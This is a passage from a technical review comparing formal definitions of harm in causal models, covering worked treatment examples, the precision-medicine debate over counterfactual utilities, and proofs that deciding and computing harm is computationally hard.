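| 20% of every group | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 25% of those who would survive Treatment 1, nobody else | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 40% of those who would die untreated, nobody else | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, everyone who dies on either treatment would have lived on the other, so the two treatments have equal BCH harm. But Treatment 2 kills 125 people who would have recovered on their own, so a doctor would presumably prefer Treatment 1. In the third row, Treatment 2 kills only people whom the disease would have killed, so the RBT harm is 0 for both treatments. Many doctors would surely still be reluctant to give a drug that kills a fifth of the people who take it. Richens and colleagues could account for this reluctance by using direct harm. Blocking the path from K to L gives a direct harm of 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 for Treatment 2 in all three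 rows.

### Three sources of the gap

Beckers and colleagues fault the RBT analysis of the example for using but-for causation, comparing each treatment only with no treatment, and taking the outcome without treatment as the default. Changing these features one at a time shows what each contributes. The table uses the original equation for C, independent traits and a default utility of 1.

| Test for causation | Alternatives considered | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 |
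|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No treatment only | 0 | 0.10 |
| But-for | All | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual cause | No treatment only | 0 | 0.20 |
| Actual cause | All | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The first row gives the RBT figures and the last row gives the BCH figures. For Treatment 1, the whole difference between them comes from considering Treatment 2 as an alternative, and the kind of causation has no effect. For Treatment 2, the harm rises from 0.10 to 0.20, but there is no single correct way to divide the increase between the two changes. Switching to actual causation first adds the full 0.10. Considering all the alternatives first adds 0.06, from patients whom Treatment 1 would have saved, and switching to actual causation then adds the remaining 0.04.

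The default is missing from this table because it can make the other two features irrelevant. A fixed default d between 0 and 1 multiplies every BCH figure by d, so Treatment 1 still does four-fifths as much harm as Treatment 2. But Beckers and colleagues also allow the default utility to vary with the context. Suppose it equals the utility the patient would have had without treatment, which is 1 for a robust patient and 0 for a frail one. Then nothing can harm a frail patient, because no outcome is below her default. The only deaths that still count as harm are those of the 100 robust patients who are allergic to Treatment 2, so every row of the table becomes 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.10 for Treatment 2.

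With that default, even the full BCH definition gives the RBT figures. So in this example the two groups mainly disagree about whether a patient who was going to die can be harmed by a treatment that fails to save her.

### Harm that depends on the other options

The BCH definition takes every alternative into account, so the harm of a drug depends on which other drugs the doctor could have used. Further calculations, with the same equations and a default of 1, show how much.

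| Available options | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both treatments | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Treatment 1 only | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Treatment 2 only | 0.40 | – | 0.20 |
| Both, and a third treatment that cures everyone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If Treatment 2 becomes unavailable, the harm of Treatment 1 falls from 0.16 to 0, even though Treatment 1 and the patients are unchanged. If a perfect third treatment appears, Treatment 1 becomes as harmful as Treatment 2. Such a figure would make little sense on a drug's label, since it would change whenever a competing drug entered or left the market. The RBT figures stay at 0 and 0.1 in both cases, as long as the default is no treatment.

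Beckers and colleagues could reply that they are measuring the harm of a choice, not a property of a drug. A doctor who gives a weaker treatment harms the patient if a cure is available, but not if the doctor has nothing better. They reason the same way about Alice, who does not harm the waiter by leaving $5 if that is all the cash she has. This is a good answer for a question about one doctor and one patient. They could also say that a doctor should give the third treatment if possible and otherwise leave it out of the model.

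Treating nobody has a harm of 0.46 because 460 of the 500 patients who die would have lived on one treatment or the other. To save all 460, a doctor would need to know each patient's traits and choose the treatment accordingly. Giving everyone the same treatment, whichever one it was, would raise the number of survivors by only 300, so the 0.46 is not an estimate of the lives lost under a policy of treating nobody.

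The comparison between policies is more reliable than the individual harm figures. The harm of treating nobody is 0.30 greater than that of Treatment 1, equal to the difference in survival. The 160 patients who needed Treatment 2 add the same harm to both policies, so they don't affect the comparison.

### If nobody gets treatment

Beckers and colleagues object to this example on the grounds that treating nobody harms nobody. With no treatment as the default action, doing nothing has an RBT harm of 0, so it would be preferable to Treatment 2, whose harm is 0.1. The objection appears in both an earlier version of the paper and the expanded one.

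The objection is correct about a doctor who only minimises harm. Such a doctor would have no reason to prefer even Treatment 1 to doing nothing, since both have an RBT harm of 0. But under Richens and colleagues' decision rule, doing nothing scores 0.5, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. Doing nothing therefore scores higher than Treatment 2 only if λ is greater than 3, and it is never the best option when Treatment 1 is available.

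However, Richens and colleagues' choice of λ weakens this defence. In the aripiprazole example, they use values of 10 and 100. With λ = 10, Treatment 2 scores −0.2, well below the 0.5 for doing nothing. If it were the only treatment, an agent with that much harm aversion would withhold it, and 300 more patients in every 1,000 would die. A patient who does not know her own traits would have little reason to want this, since her risk of death would be 50% instead of 20%.

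Richens and colleagues could answer that λ should depend on what is at stake. Someone with tolerable symptoms may reasonably demand far more benefit for each unit of harm than someone with a disease that kills half its victims. That seems right, but it means a value of λ suited to one branch of medicine can be disastrous in another.

They could also change the default action, as they do for a doctor who fails to give a treatment the guidelines require. The harms under each default are as follows.

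| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

With Treatment 1 as the default, neglect is the most harmful option and Treatment 1 the least, which seems to be the order everyone wants. But if the guidelines recommend Treatment 2 and the analyst takes that as the default, the measure implies that a harm-averse doctor will choose Treatment 2, which is the opposite of the preference the example was supposed to explain.

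Minimising BCH harm can also lead to withholding a treatment that saves lives. Suppose the only available drug cures 60% of patients and kills the other 40%, and that the allergy is again independent of robustness. Of 1,000 patients, 600 survive with the drug and 500 without it. The drug causes 400 deaths, so its BCH harm is 0.4. Without it, 500 patients die, but the drug would have saved only the 300 who are not allergic, so the harm of doing nothing is 0.3. A doctor who minimises BCH harm therefore treats nobody, and 100 more patients die. Under the RBT rule, with no treatment as the default, the drug has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0.2, so the doctor gives it if λ is below 0.5.

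## The debate over harm in precision medicine from 2023

Both explanations of why doctors would favour Treatment 1 over Treatment 2 rely on what would have happened to the same patients under another option. Some statisticians think doctors should ignore such facts when they choose a treatment. Since 2023 they have argued about this with researchers who work on causal models, in the context of precision medicine, which fits treatment to each patient's characteristics. The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* treats this debate as a simpler form of the dispute over the BCH definition and the RBT measure.

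### Two views of when to treat

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, defend the usual rule of statistical decision theory, which is that a doctor should treat a patient if the average treatment effect (ATE) is positive. The ATE is the recovery rate with treatment minus the recovery rate without it, among patients who share this patient's known characteristics. In their running example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it, so the ATE is 0.28 and everyone should be treated. If there are too few doses, the patients with the largest ATEs come first. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries.

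Dawid and Senn were responding to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who aimed in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) to infer how an individual would fare both with and without a treatment. Mueller and Pearl want doctors to consider two further probabilities. The probability of benefit is the chance that a patient would recover if treated and die if not. The probability of harm is the chance that she would die if treated and recover if not.

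### How the two rules are related

There are four types of patient, and r stands for the share who recover either way.

| Type of patient | If treated | If untreated | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | Recovers | Recovers | r |
| Benefits | Recovers | Dies | Pr(benefit) |
| Is harmed | Dies | Recovers | Pr(harm) |
| Dies either way | Dies | Dies | The remainder |

The patients who recover if treated are the first two types, so their share is r + Pr(benefit). The patients who recover if untreated are the first and third types, with a share of r + Pr(harm). Subtracting one from the other removes r:

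Pr(recovery if treated) − Pr(recovery if untreated) = Pr(benefit) − Pr(harm).

The left side is the ATE, and the equation is Richens and colleagues' Theorem 1 for this simple case. Treating when the ATE is positive is therefore the same as treating when benefit is more probable than harm. Someone who gives harm extra weight could instead treat only if

Pr(benefit) > (1 + λ) Pr(harm).

With λ = 0, this is Dawid and Senn's rule. For any λ, it is the RBT decision rule when recovery has utility 1, death has utility 0 and the default action is no treatment. The expected harm is then Pr(harm) for treatment and zero for no treatment. The harm-penalised utility is r + Pr(benefit) − λPr(harm) for treatment and r + Pr(harm) for no treatment, so treatment scores higher exactly when the inequality holds. If λ is positive, the inequality is equivalent to Pr(harm) < ATE/λ.

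Beckers and colleagues say that Mueller and Pearl do not state this rule. Dawid and Senn suggest it as one way to balance the two probabilities and propose requiring three times as much benefit as harm, or λ = 2 in the notation used here. They add in a footnote that Mueller and Pearl had made a parallel argument with a factor of two in an earlier blog post.

### What a trial cannot measure

A randomised trial measures the two recovery rates but cannot determine what share of patients belongs to each of the four types. In the running example, Pr(benefit) is at least 0.28, the value it has if there is no harm. It is at most 0.49, because everyone who benefits is among the 49% who recover with treatment. Pr(harm) is always 0.28 less than Pr(benefit), so it lies between 0 and 0.21.

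Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe the difficulty more generally by distinguishing two kinds of utility. An interventionist utility depends only on the treatment a patient gets and what then happens to her, while a counterfactual utility also depends on what would have happened to her otherwise. The standard rule maximises the expected interventionist utility, which a trial can estimate.

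A trial is also enough for some counterfactual utilities. The gain for each type of patient is the utility of treating her minus the utility of not treating her. If the gains for the benefited and harmed types add up to the same total as the gains for the other two types, the unknown shares cancel out. Under the harm-penalised utility, the gain is 1 for a patient who benefits, −(1 + λ) for one who is harmed and 0 for the others. The condition is then 1 − (1 + λ) = 0, which holds only if λ = 0, so any harm aversion makes the comparison depend on a quantity that the trial does not measure.

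### Patients who choose for themselves

Mueller and Pearl narrow the range by adding data on patients who chose their own treatment. In their main example, the trial gives both men and women a recovery rate of 49% with treatment and 21% without it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the treatment. Men recover at a rate of 70% whether they choose treatment or decline it, while women recover at a rate of 27% if they choose it and 70% if they decline it.

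Men who decline treatment and recover make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. The recovery rate among all men if none were treated is also 21%, so none of the men who would choose treatment would recover without it. The same reasoning gives the other rates in the table.

| Group | Share of that sex | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
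| Men who would decline it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose treatment | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would decline it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

For men, Pr(benefit) is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and Pr(harm) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For women, Pr(benefit) is 0.28 and Pr(harm) is zero. A doctor with λ = 2 would treat the women but not the men, because 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21. Dawid and Senn object that withholding treatment would cut the men's recovery rate from 49% to 21%, which they find hard to regard as ethical.

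Giving each man the option he would choose is better than either policy, since 70% of the men would then recover. The standard rule recommends this if the doctor knows the patient's preference, because the preference is one more known characteristic. Dawid and Senn agree, but they concentrate on the case where the doctor does not know the preference, although in practice the doctor could usually ask.

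In a 2023 commentary, Mueller and Pearl used the men's figures to argue that only a counterfactual analysis would detect the harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the comparison was uneven because only the counterfactual analysis used the data from outside the trial. If both analyses use those data, the ordinary average effect for men who would decline treatment is a fall of 70 percentage points, so the standard method finds the harm and identifies who suffers it.

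They prove that, with both kinds of data, one can show that Pr(harm) is positive exactly when one can show that treatment lowers the recovery rate of those who would choose it or of those who would decline it. The theorem counters the claim that counterfactuals are needed to detect harm, but it does not settle how much weight harm should get. If treatment raises the recovery rate in both groups, neither method can prove that treatment harms anyone, but Pr(harm) may still be well above zero, and a harm-averse doctor may still hesitate to treat.

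Combining the data also requires the patients inside and outside the trial to be alike, including in which treatment they would choose. Dawid and Senn think this is very implausible. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which compared lumiracoxib with naproxen in some centres and with ibuprofen in others. The protocols were nearly identical, but the patients in the two parts differed at the start, and so did the results for those taking lumiracoxib. Patients in a trial and patients in ordinary medical records would probably differ more.

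### More deaths, and deaths of an unknown kind

Sarvet and Stensrud point out that more people will in general die if policy-makers maximise counterfactual utilities. This follows from the definitions, since the standard rule minimises deaths. A harm-averse doctor could answer that a death caused by treatment is worse than one that treatment would have prevented. Except in extreme cases, however, no patient or relative could ever find out which kind of death had occurred, so counting the deaths under a policy does not show whether it reduced harm. Dawid and Senn go further and doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened to an individual under the other option, unless the world is fully deterministic.

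Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether "first, do no harm" refers to counterfactual harm. If a new treatment has the same death rate as the old one, a doctor who prescribes it can meet the standard of care, even though it may kill some patients whom the old one would have saved. Under their interventionist definition, a treatment is harmful only if patients with the same relevant characteristics do worse with it on average. Treatments 1 and 2 both leave 80% of patients alive, so neither is harmful compared with the other. Anyone who accepts this definition must regard the doctors' supposed preference for Treatment 1 as a mistake or explain it another way.

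*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends counterfactual utilities by deriving them from axioms about preferences, and concludes that using them is coherent. It also argues that statisticians should not prescribe which utilities decision-makers adopt. This is a good reply to the charge that caring about counterfactual harm is irrational, but Pr(harm) remains just as hard to measure.

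### Deciding without an exact figure

Beckers returned to the measurement problem with David Watson in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers 2026). They set aside the dispute over the default action and ask when the available data are enough to apply the rule. Treatment is justified if Pr(harm) < ATE/λ, so the doctor may need only an upper bound on Pr(harm).

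One of Dawid and Senn's own examples shows this. The trial again gives 49% and 21%, a difference of 0.28, and data from outside the trial narrow Pr(harm) to between 0 and 0.12. With λ = 2, the limit on Pr(harm) is 0.28/2 = 0.14, so the rule recommends treatment for every value in that range, even though the exact figure is still unknown, as Dawid and Senn complain.

Watson and Beckers add an example with different data from outside the trial, where Pr(harm) could be as high as 0.16 and the rule with λ = 2 does not determine whether to treat. They then assume that treatment never lowers the probability of recovery, whatever a patient's unobserved characteristics, an assumption that the data can contradict but not confirm. This reduces the upper bound on Pr(harm) to 0.115, and the rule recommends treatment.

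Harm is possible under this assumption because the outcome in their models is partly random even when all its causes are fixed. The outcomes with and without treatment are independent given those causes. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery without a drug and a 60% chance with it. Pr(harm) is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and Pr(benefit) is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With λ = 2, Pr(harm) exceeds its limit of 0.1/2 = 0.05, so the doctor withholds the drug even though it improves every patient's chance of recovery.

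Watson and Beckers acknowledge that a λ chosen for deterministic models is too demanding here, and suggest using the Pr(harm) of an ineffective treatment as a guide. In this example, though, any λ of 0.5 or more rules out the drug. It is hard to see why a patient would want a doctor even that harm-averse when the drug is better for everyone who takes it. Their model also avoids Dawid and Senn's objection to determinism only by assuming a relation between the two outcomes that no trial can check.

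### Is the BCH reading fair?

Beckers and colleagues describe Dawid and Senn's rule as the case where λ = 0, and Mueller and Pearl's proposal as a generalisation of it. They conclude that the objections to the RBT measure also apply to Mueller and Pearl's proposal, because it uses but-for causation and its default action is no treatment. They group Sarvet and Stensrud with Dawid and Senn, and say that both pairs face the known limitations of maximising expected utility.

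The point about the default accurately describes Mueller and Pearl's measure, which also implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The point about but-for causation matters little here because the debate uses models with only one treatment variable and one outcome variable. With no other variables to hold fixed, the but-for causes and the actual causes are the same. They can differ only if the model also includes variables for how patients die, for example when a drug kills patients who would otherwise have died of their disease. The objection to comparing each treatment separately with no treatment also does not apply when there is only one treatment.

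The reading is less successful as a criticism of Dawid and Senn. In such simple models, minimising expected BCH harm is the same as maximising expected utility, with any utility above the default counted as equal to the default. With only two outcomes and any default above the utility of death, that means treating when the ATE is positive, which is Dawid and Senn's rule. In the case under debate, the BCH definition therefore agrees with Dawid and Senn, who reject the use of counterfactuals, and a trial provides enough information to apply it.

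That agreement covers only the choice between the two options. If the default is recovery, the expected harm is Pr(harm) for treating and Pr(benefit) for not treating. Nobody can observe these joint probabilities. Beckers and colleagues do not discuss this objection in their account of the debate, but it also applies to their own figures for Treatments 1 and 2, because survival rates could not confirm the assumptions behind those figures.

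Sarvet and Stensrud "concur" with Dawid and Senn only in part. In their 2023 paper they write that they "do not here promote either approach", although most of their points count against counterfactual utilities. In the rejoinder they say they support Dawid's project of doing without unobservable quantities, while continuing to use some counterfactual language.

Beckers and colleagues also say that the debate is only about harm to a single individual, although Dawid and Senn discuss how to share out scarce doses in a population, and Sarvet and Stensrud are concerned with public policy. Neither pair considers who bears the harm. Giving the doses to the patients for whom the treatment has the largest effect produces the most recoveries, but it could leave an entire ethnic group or neighbourhood without any doses.

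## How hard harm is to compute

In their reply of November 2022, Richens and colleagues also objected that the BCH definition is intractable to compute except in simple causal models with low-dimensional variables. They added that it could not be used for their own model of aripiprazole, in which the dose and the outcome both vary continuously. In a known context, the RBT measure requires solving the equations only twice, once with the actual action and once with the default. The BCH definition can require solving them many more times.

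Their source was Beckers and colleagues, who had conceded a month earlier that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but said this was unlikely to be a problem in practice. The expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, a preprint still under review, gives proofs and a longer defence.

### Searching by brute force

The obvious way to compute the harm of X = x in a known context is to try everything.

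1. Solve the equations to find the actual outcome o. If its utility is at or above the default d, the harm is zero and the search is over.
2. Pick an alternative value x′ and a set W of other variables, leaving out the outcome.
3. Set X to x′, hold W at its actual values, and solve the equations again to get o′.
4. Take the lower of d and the utility of o′, and subtract the utility of o.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every combination of x′ and W. The harm is the largest figure, or zero if none is positive.

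This is enough when the event is a single variable. If the event combines several variables, one must also check AC3, which requires that no smaller part of it would suffice.

In the self-driving car example, the event is steering into the fence (F = 1), and the only alternative is doing nothing (F = 0). The other variables are C (whether there is a stationary car), FH (whether Bob's car hits the fence) and CH (whether Bob's car hits the stationary car). These three variables have eight subsets, including the empty set. The table shows the results of setting F to 0 when the default utility is 1 and Bob's actual utility is 0.5.

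| Held at actual values | FH | CH | Bob's utility | Harm relative to this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FH, with or without C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CH, with or without C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FH and CH, with or without C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The harm is therefore 0.5. If the car could also have alerted Bob, there would be two alternatives and 16 combinations.

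An event with k possible values and n other variables gives (k − 1) · 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work. The next table assumes k = 2 and a computer that solves the equations a billion times a second.

| Other variables | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 billionths of a second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
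| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The search needs to cover only the variables on a causal path from the event to the outcome. Holding a variable fixed makes no difference if the event cannot affect it or if it cannot affect the outcome. For example, steering cannot affect whether there is a stationary car, so C keeps its actual value whether or not one holds it fixed. In the car's case, only FH and CH are on such a path, so there are four sets to check. A model with thousands of variables may have only a few on such paths.

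### Why no fast method is known

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the problem's size. Brute force does not run in polynomial time, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any such power. There is strong evidence that no cleverer method does either.

The evidence comes from NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for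 every problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Halpern showed in 2015 that deciding whether a single-variable event is an actual cause is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given x′ and W, one can check the causal claim by solving the equations again. In a dispute, someone who has found a suitable contingency can prove the claim immediately, while someone who denies it may have to rule out every contingency.

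Halpern showed that the problem is as hard as satisfiability by turning formulas into causal models. In his construction, X acts as a master switch for lights A₁ to Aₙ, which represent the formula's variables, so Aᵢ = X. A further variable Y is 1 if X = 1 and the pattern of lights makes the formula true. The switch is off, so every variable is 0. Turning it on turns on every light except those in W, the set held at 0, so choosing W is the same as choosing which variables in the formula are false. X = 0 is therefore a cause of Y = 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

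One example is the formula "A₁ or A₂, but not both". Turning on the switch lights both lamps, so the formula is still false and the but-for test finds no cause. But if A₁ is held at 0 when the switch is turned on, only A₂ lights and the formula becomes true. X = 0 is therefore an actual cause of the formula being false.

When an event combines several variables, the minimality condition adds a co-NP question, meaning one where every "no" has a proof that is easy to check. The proof here is a smaller part of the event that meets the other conditions for causation by itself. A question is in the class DP if its answer is yes exactly when the answers to an NP question and a co-NP question are both yes. For example, the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly k members if there is a group of k (an NP question) and no group of k + 1 (a co-NP question). By Halpern's general theorem,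 deciding actual causation is DP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in DP.

His proof treats the two halves separately, showing that one is NP-complete and the other co-NP-complete. This alone does not make the combination DP-complete, but a small model is enough to prove that it is. The model has two formulas, φ and ψ, and two switches, P and Q, both off. The lights that stand for the formulas' variables all follow P. Y is 1 if both switches are on and φ is true, or if only P is on and ψ is true. If ψ is satisfiable, changing P alone can make Y = 1, so the pair is not minimal. The pair is therefore a cause of Y = 0 exactly when φ is satisfiable and ψ is not, and deciding that is a standard DP-complete problem.

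Deciding causation is harder still under the definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005. According to *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), the problem is complete for classes one level higher, even for single-variable events. The definition allows contingencies that did not actually occur, and it requires checking that the effect persists however many of those changes are undone, so even checking a single contingency can be hard.

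### From causes to harms

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harms someone is also DP-complete. Suppose we want to know whether X = x caused φ. We add an outcome variable O, which is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. We give O = 1 a utility of 0 and O = 0 a utility of 1, and set the default utility to 1. H1 then holds because the actual utility is 0, and H2 holds exactly when X = x caused φ. Any fast method for detecting harm would therefore also detect causes quickly. Detecting strict harm is just as hard, because no outcome has a utility below 0 and so H3 always holds.

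Detecting harm is computationally no harder than detecting causation, because the definition of harm adds only a few comparisons of utilities. For events that involve a single variable, as in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's examples, the problem is NP-complete, which follows from the same argument and Halpern's result on causation.

They claim that computing the amount of harm is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. This class contains the quantities that can be computed in polynomial time with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question at once. The number of questions may grow only as fast as the logarithm of the problem's size.

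Binary search needs few questions because each outcome gives at most one possible amount of harm. It lists the possible amounts in order, checks whether the harm is at least as large as the middle one, discards half the list and repeats. Ten questions are enough for 1,000 possible amounts. In the printed proof, the oracle's question covers alternatives to the event but not sets of variables to hold fixed. This omission is easy to correct, since a proof that the harm is at least h can specify the set W as well as the alternative x′.

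### A gap in the proof for amounts

The other half of the proof is supposed to show that computing the amount is as hard as any problem in the class, and it needs a larger repair. This half starts from the problem of finding the largest number of variables that can be true in an assignment that satisfies a formula. If there is no such assignment, the answer is −1.

Beckers and colleagues build a model with variables A₁ to Aₙ for the formula, a variable C that is 1 if the formula is true, and another variable X. The outcome O is the number of Aᵢ that are 1 if C and X are both 1, and −1 otherwise. The utility equals O, and the default utility is n + 1, which is higher than O can be. They claim that the harm caused by all the Aᵢ being 0 is one more than the answer to the original problem.

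As printed, the argument fails. The equation for X keeps it at 0, and the event includes only the Aᵢ, so O stays at −1 whatever values the Aᵢ take, and the harm is always zero. Beckers and colleagues apparently meant X to change too, since they mention assigning it the value 1. But adding X to the event violates minimality in most cases. If the best assignment makes only three of ten variables true, changing those three and X is enough to produce the same outcome, so the full set is not a cause and its harm is zero.

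Halpern's master switch repairs the proof, although the preprint does not use it here. The event becomes X = 0 alone, each Aᵢ equals X, and C is removed. If X = 1 and the formula is true, let O be the number of Aᵢ that are 1; otherwise, let O be −1. Switching X to 1 while holding some of the Aᵢ at 0 can now produce any assignment. If the best satisfying assignment has k true variables, the harm is k − (−1) = k + 1, as the proof requires. If no assignment satisfies the formula, O stays at −1 and the harm is zero. For "A₁ or A₂, but not both", k is 1 and the harm is 2. Minimality is no longer a problem because the event is a single variable, so the theorem holds, and computing the amount of harm is hard even for single-variable events.

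### Continuous doses and large actions

The BCH definition does not strictly cover the aripiprazole model, because Beckers and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each variable has finitely many values. But the definition is easy to extend to this model. No variables lie between the dose and the outcome, so there is nothing to hold fixed, and the harm to each patient depends only on her actual utility, the default and the utility of her best dose. Finding the dose with the least expected harm doesn't require knowing each patient's best dose, because minimising expected harm in such a model means maximising the expected value of utility capped at the default.

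Continuous doses make the yes-or-no definition less informative. A patient whose utility is below the default would nearly always have done slightly better on a slightly different dose, so almost any dose counts as harming her. The quantitative definition is more informative here because the harm is small when the possible improvement is small.

The objection is more serious for actions with many parts. An action made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions has 1,048,575 alternatives, even if no other variables are held fixed. The RBT measure compares the action with only one of these, the default. Under either approach, an agent choosing the best action may have to search all the alternatives, but someone using the RBT measure to judge a single past action does not.

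### Are real cases easier?

Beckers and colleagues do not expect complexity to be a major obstacle, for three reasons. One is that many cases involve few variables with few possible values. This is true of their own examples and may be true of many legal disputes, but it applies less to machine-learning models with many interacting variables. A modeller can leave out variables to reduce the running time, but doing so can also change the verdict.

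Beckers and colleagues also suspect that symmetry will simplify large policy decisions, though they give no theorem or large worked example. The example of Treatments 1 and 2 has a thousand patients but only six groups, so each treatment needs only one calculation per group. Symmetry can also shorten the search for contingencies. If 100 variables are interchangeable and have the same actual value, only the number held fixed matters, which leaves 101 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The saving shrinks as people differ more from one another.

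The theorems cover only a single known context, so uncertainty about the context adds computation. With 20 independent yes-or-no factors there are about a million contexts, and each may need its own search. The RBT measure also has to be averaged over these contexts, but it takes little computation in each one.

Their remaining reason is that but-for causation often suffices. The but-for test holds nothing fixed, so it needs only one calculation for each alternative, but it fails in cases of preemption.

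Engineers use fault trees to trace a system's failure back to failures of its components, through gates that require either all of their inputs or at least one. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies causation in trees whose gates contain no negation. In these trees, checking whether a set of failures is a cause under Halpern's modified definition takes polynomial time. (The paper's list of contributions states the opposite, apparently by mistake.) Repairing a component in such a tree can never make anything else fail, so holding other failures at their actual values can only keep the system broken, and the but-for test is enough. But Batman's case needs a negation, because the cannonball kills him only if the heart attack has *not* already done so. These trees are easy to analyse partly because they cannot represent that kind of preemption.

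Models with no variables between the inputs and the outcome also require no search for contingencies. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) reports that deciding causation in two-valued models of depth 2 is co-NP-complete. The remaining difficulty is checking that a large set of inputs is minimal, which is unnecessary for a single input.

In other models, finding out whether the but-for test is enough can be as hard as the full search. With Halpern's master switch, the test gives no cause whenever the formula is false when all its variables are true. Checking that answer requires finding out whether some other assignment satisfies the formula.

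For a single-variable event, the but-for test still gives a lower bound on the amount of harm, because holding nothing fixed is one of the contingencies the definition allows. When the person's actual utility is below the default, the difference is an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, no further search is needed. For the car that hit the fence, the bounds are 0 and 0.5, so one must check whether holding CH fixed changes the result.
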